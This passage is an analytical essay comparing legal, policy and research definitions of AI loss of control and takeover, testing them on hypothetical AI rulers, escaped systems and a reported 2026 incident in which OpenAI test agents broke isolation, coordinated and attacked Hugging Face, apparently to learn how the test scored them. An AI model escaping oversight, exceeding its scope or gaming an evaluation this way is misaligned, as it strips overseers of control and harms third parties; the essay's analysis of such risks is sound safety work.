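On the day that bill became law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Congress. Their bill lists seven kinds of behaviour, any of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". These include acting against instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism. On a literal reading, a chatbot that answers in French after its user asked for English has caused a loss-of-control scenario. The last item is unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity", but the punctuation suggests that the harm condition applies only to that item.

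RAND defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments and developers adopt a clear, shared definition, and warns that no clear thresholds exist for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

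### Permanence, intent and gain

None of these five wordings requires the loss to be permanent. The International AI Safety Report comes closest, but it includes losses that are extremely costly, though still possible, to reverse. In the EU's Code, being difficult or impossible to reverse is only one of several characteristics that can help make a risk systemic.

The difficulty and harm of regaining control also depend on how well people have prepared. Gruetzemacher argues that better security, such as a physical switch for shutting down power supplies, could turn an "impossible" scenario into an "extremely costly" one. He also recommends making food supplies more resilient, so that a shutdown would do less harm. If a city stored enough food to live through a long stoppage, removing its AI ruler might no longer be "extremely costly", and the 2026 wording might no longer apply to the ruler.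 That result is reasonable for an emergency planner, who mainly wants to know how bad it would be to act, although it would be odd for an AI to stop being out of control because people had stored food.

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. He doesn't list the people who run this infrastructure, although a strike could interrupt any part of it. Anyone using his framework to plan for an AI with human staff would have to add them to the list.

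The EU's wording can be read in two ways, which give different answers for one of the five cases, the ruler on one site. On the first reading, people have lost control of a model only when they can't direct it, modify it or shut it down, just as someone who has lost the ability to walk, talk or eat has normally lost all three. The ruler then wouldn't count, because its maintenance crew could shut it down. The wording could also mean that losing any one of the three abilities is enough, in which case the ruler counts as soon as nobody can reliably direct it.

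Definitions also differ on whether intent matters, and whose. RAND's definition concerns consequences that people didn't intend. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill covers an AI that pursues goals its designers or operators didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses AI systems that undermine oversight, possibly because someone told them to. The relevant chapter excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer oversee it. The Singapore Consensus has a similar definition of loss of control but includes passive cases.

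The definitions also differ on who must have lost control. In the International AI Safety Report, the AI has to be outside *anyone's* control, so a stolen model that obeys the criminal gang that took it doesn't count, even though its developer has lost control of it. California's law refers to the developer or user, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* looks only at whether developers can still predict or steer their system. Chin and colleagues' definition focuses least on the AI itself and is about people setting and achieving goals.

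None of the five official wordings requires an AI to gain anything. An AI that nobody can direct or switch off has escaped human control even if it only plays chess against itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which reviews how researchers use the term "loss of control", describes an idea closer to takeover. This is "control inversion", a phrase from Anthony Aguirre, in which the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. The phrase fits the ruler with human staff but not the chess-playing AI.

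This may be sensible for regulators, who want to act before an AI has power over anyone. But it means a law against loss of control isn't a law against takeover, and counting loss-of-control incidents is a poor way to judge how close a takeover is.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works to see what people who write about loss of control describe. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others included two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war.

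They plotted the 12 on a graph of severity against persistence. Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence means how difficult it is to stop the harm from continuing. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up.

The graph led them to distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
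- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

Stix and colleagues set the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they took from a 2011 American government study of threats to national security and adjusted for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight counted as bounded loss of control, and the four involving extinction counted as strict. None fell below the border, which is partly why they don't count deviations as loss of control. For the same reason, they think the EU's definition shouldn't cover cases like that of a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything.

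To place a scenario on the graph, they converted its cost in dollars, $c$, into a score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} c}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds nearly 7 points. The $1.4 billion border is at 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

The paper uses the same dollar figure for both axes, severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately. It acknowledges this and describes the two as nearly equivalent for these 12 cases. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, so the graph plots one measurement twice and can't show an event that is mild and permanent, or terrible and brief.

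The ruler with human staff could be mild and permanent. Suppose it takes power with little fighting, does $500 million of damage, and then keeps the shops open and the trains running because it needs its workers. Its score is

$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(5 \times 10^{8})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})} \approx 59$$

which is below 62. By cost alone, an AI that governed the world would be a deviation, in the same group as the deleted database.

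Stix and colleagues wouldn't accept that result, because their descriptions of the three degrees also depend on how hard the event is to contain. If people could remove the ruler, but only with great difficulty, the event seems to belong with bounded loss of control. If they could never remove it, the event is too persistent to be bounded, but it isn't strict either if strict loss of control requires the greatest possible harm. At one point they place the border between bounded and strict loss of control where humanity absolutely loses control over its future. A permanent AI ruler would cross that border even if it killed no one. However, they exclude human disempowerment from their study because it is too uncertain, so they never say which reading is right.

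Leaving it out removes the cases in which the meaning of control is most in doubt, though the omission is understandable because nobody knows how to measure the harm of being ruled. Gruetzemacher includes such cases among his "impossible" scenarios, which don't always lead to extinction and may instead leave humanity permanently marginalised.

A simple improvement would be to measure persistence in years. The graph could then show that the ruler scores low on cost and high on time. The 0-to-5 scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* wouldn't help much, because its top level requires large-scale harm as well as a failure of corrective measures.

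### What forecasters ask

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Under this wording, the disempowerment must be permanent, but no AI has to gain power, so a permanent human dictatorship that relied on AI could count.

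The word "similarly" leaves it unclear whether the ruler with human staff counts. A researcher who thinks that being ruled forever is about as bad as extinction would include it. Another might leave it out, thinking that a well-fed population with good hospitals has suffered nothing comparable. The two could give different answers even if they expected the same future.

The median answer was 5%. A separate group of respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so either the two groups happened to differ or mentioning control made people think of different events. Neither number is therefore a precise estimate of the chance of takeover.

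The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more exact definition in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world's annual output stays below $1 trillion or its population stays below a million. The median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

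The ruler with human staff would easily fail this test. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, and an AI that needs millions of workers would have to keep much of that economy going. Someone could therefore be certain that an AI will rule the world by 2100 and still answer 0%. A long-running series of questions on the forecasting website Metaculus has the same limitation. It defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years, and forecasters then predict whether AI would be the cause. Counting deaths makes a question easier to settle, but it misses any takeover in which the AI has a reason to keep people alive.

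### Seven days in power

Political scientists who count coups must also decide when a group has taken over a country. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the head of government. They treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded.

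In April 2002, Pedro Carmona declared himself president of Venezuela after officers removed Hugo Chávez. Chávez was back within two days, so the coup failed. If Carmona had held power for two weeks before losing it, the coup would have succeeded, even though his rule would have been a brief interruption in the country's history.

The rule requires neither permanence nor independence. It also separates attempts from successes, which none of the definitions of loss of control does clearly.

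Seven days would be too short for an AI that depends on people, though. If its generators had ten days of fuel, it could stay in command for a week after everyone had stopped working for it, and would pass the test only because of that stored fuel. The period must outlast the AI's stocks of anything people could quickly withhold. A year would outlast fuel and most food supplies, but not the working life of the chips.

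The coup definition also requires the attempt to be overt, so an AI that ruled secretly through a human president wouldn't count.

### How the definitions treat the five cases

The table applies each wording as literally as possible. For the coup rule, it ignores the requirement that the plotters be human.

| Definition | Escaped system | Ruler with human staff | Ruler on one site | Obedient automated economy | Unplanned handover |
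|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for its developer | Yes, at least if its staff can't refuse | Depends on the meaning of "or" | No | Unclear: people could replace any one model but not all of them |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Only if removing it is extremely costly | Yes, if stopping it is extremely costly | Only if shutting the site is extremely costly | No | Yes by the wording, but the chapter sets such cases aside |
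| California's SB 53 (reportable loss of control) | Only if it hurts someone | Only if it hurts someone | Only if it hurts someone | No | Only if a particular model hurts someone |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, if each system does the job it was given |
| RAND | Yes, if the results could be catastrophic | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, or bounded if the damage is great enough | Bounded if people can remove it, otherwise unclear | Deviation or bounded, depending on the damage | No | Out of scope |
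| AI Impacts | No | Only if permanent and about as severe as extinction | Only if permanent and about as severe as extinction | No | Only if permanent and about as severe as extinction |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | No, if the economy and population survive | No, if the economy and population survive | No | No, if the economy and population survive |
| Metaculus | No | Only if a tenth of humanity dies | Only if a tenth of humanity dies | No | Only if a tenth of humanity dies |
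| Powell and Thyne's coup rule | No | Yes, after seven days | Yes, after seven days | No | No, because nobody seizes power |

The obedient automated economy is the only case on which the definitions all agree. None of them counts an AI system's ability to manage without people as enough, by itself, for loss of control or takeover. Stix and colleagues call a similar condition a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong.

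The definitions differ most on the AI ruler with human staff. California's law might not cover this case at all. If the AI took power without hurting anybody, developers would not have to report it as a loss of control. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity from catastrophic risk, which could matter if the AI governed through officials who were acting lawfully. The office that receives the reports might also be taking orders from the AI by then.

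### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

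According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would clearly count this as a loss-of-control scenario, because the agents went beyond what their operators intended. A definition based on whether developers can predict and steer their systems would count it too. RAND's definition would count it if the consequences could have been catastrophic, and people will disagree about whether they could have been.

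Whether the incident fits the EU's wording depends again on how the "or" is read. OpenAI had failed to direct the agents reliably, but it could still shut them down. Even if losing one of these abilities is enough, the Code is about risks that could significantly affect the European market, and one break-in may not qualify.

The incident doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's 2026 definition, because OpenAI could regain control without extreme cost. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it is a deviation unless the damage exceeded about $1.4 billion. Under California's law, it would be a reportable loss of control only if it led to death or injury. The law has another category for models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to produce. OpenAI's test was designed to produce hacking, but lawyers could dispute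 whether it was also designed to produce secret cooperation between agents.

The incident wouldn't count under any of the forecasting questions, and it wasn't a takeover in any ordinary sense. The agents got into another company's computers, but they had no command over its staff or anyone else.

They were also running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them without asking anyone's permission. This dependence made them much easier to contain than the escaped system would be. However, it did not prevent the attack, because OpenAI didn't know whose agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

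*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control, for AI that works on a developer's own systems, by whether people can still reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the AI does. A developer can lose some of these abilities without losing them all. OpenAI could halt its agents, but it had failed to constrain them, and for several days it hadn't traced the attack to them. The agents' dependence on OpenAI's hardware secured only the ability to halt them, and OpenAI would have lost that too if an agent had a copy running on somebody else's hardware.

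### What a usable definition has to state

Most of the disagreements in the table come from things that the definitions leave unstated. A definition of takeover that two people could apply and get the same answer would have to specify:

- *Who gains.* It should exclude a dictator whose AI does as he says, and state whether many separate AI systems can count together.
- *Over what.* Controlling one company's servers is very different from controlling the world's armies.
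- *Against whose opposition.* If nobody has objected to the AI's decisions, it may only be a popular adviser.
- *For how long.* The period should be long enough to outlast the AI's stocks, but it needn't be for ever.
- *With what remaining dependence.* An AI that still needs a million workers and one that needs none could both be in command, but people have very different chances of removing them.

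The AI Impacts question could be rewritten like this:

> What is the probability that, before 2050, AI systems that no person or group can overrule will decide how armies and public money are used in countries with more than half of the world's people, and that officials will keep carrying out those decisions for a year after their governments or legislatures order them to stop?

A follow-up question would cover dependence on humans: "If this happens, how many people would have to stop work to shut the systems down within a month?" Forecasters could answer fewer than 1,000, 1,000 to a million, more than a million, or that no number would be enough. With a separate question, people who think takeover requires independence from humans could use the same forecast as people who don't, but they would count only the last answer as takeover.

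The escaped system doesn't meet the new test, and the obedient automated economy doesn't either, because it would stop when told to. The ruler with human staff meets it after a year of open defiance. So does the ruler on one site, if nobody has destroyed it by then. The unplanned handover meets it once governments have tried and failed for a year to take the decisions back, even though none of the systems sought power. Anyone who thinks a takeover requires an AI to seek power could add that condition, but it would be much harder to check.

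The test would miss an AI so persuasive or frightening that no government ever ordered it to stop, and an AI that chose the government. Adding "or would have ordered them to stop if they had dared" would cover both, but then nobody could apply the test just by looking at what had happened. It seems better to accept that the test will miss some takeovers, and to ask separately whether officials still overrule AI advice when they disagree with it.

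A year of defiance is also far too long for a government to wait before starting an emergency response. The question is meant for forecasting, and an emergency trigger would have to come much earlier, perhaps on the first day that officials carried out an AI's decision after someone with the authority to cancel it had done so.
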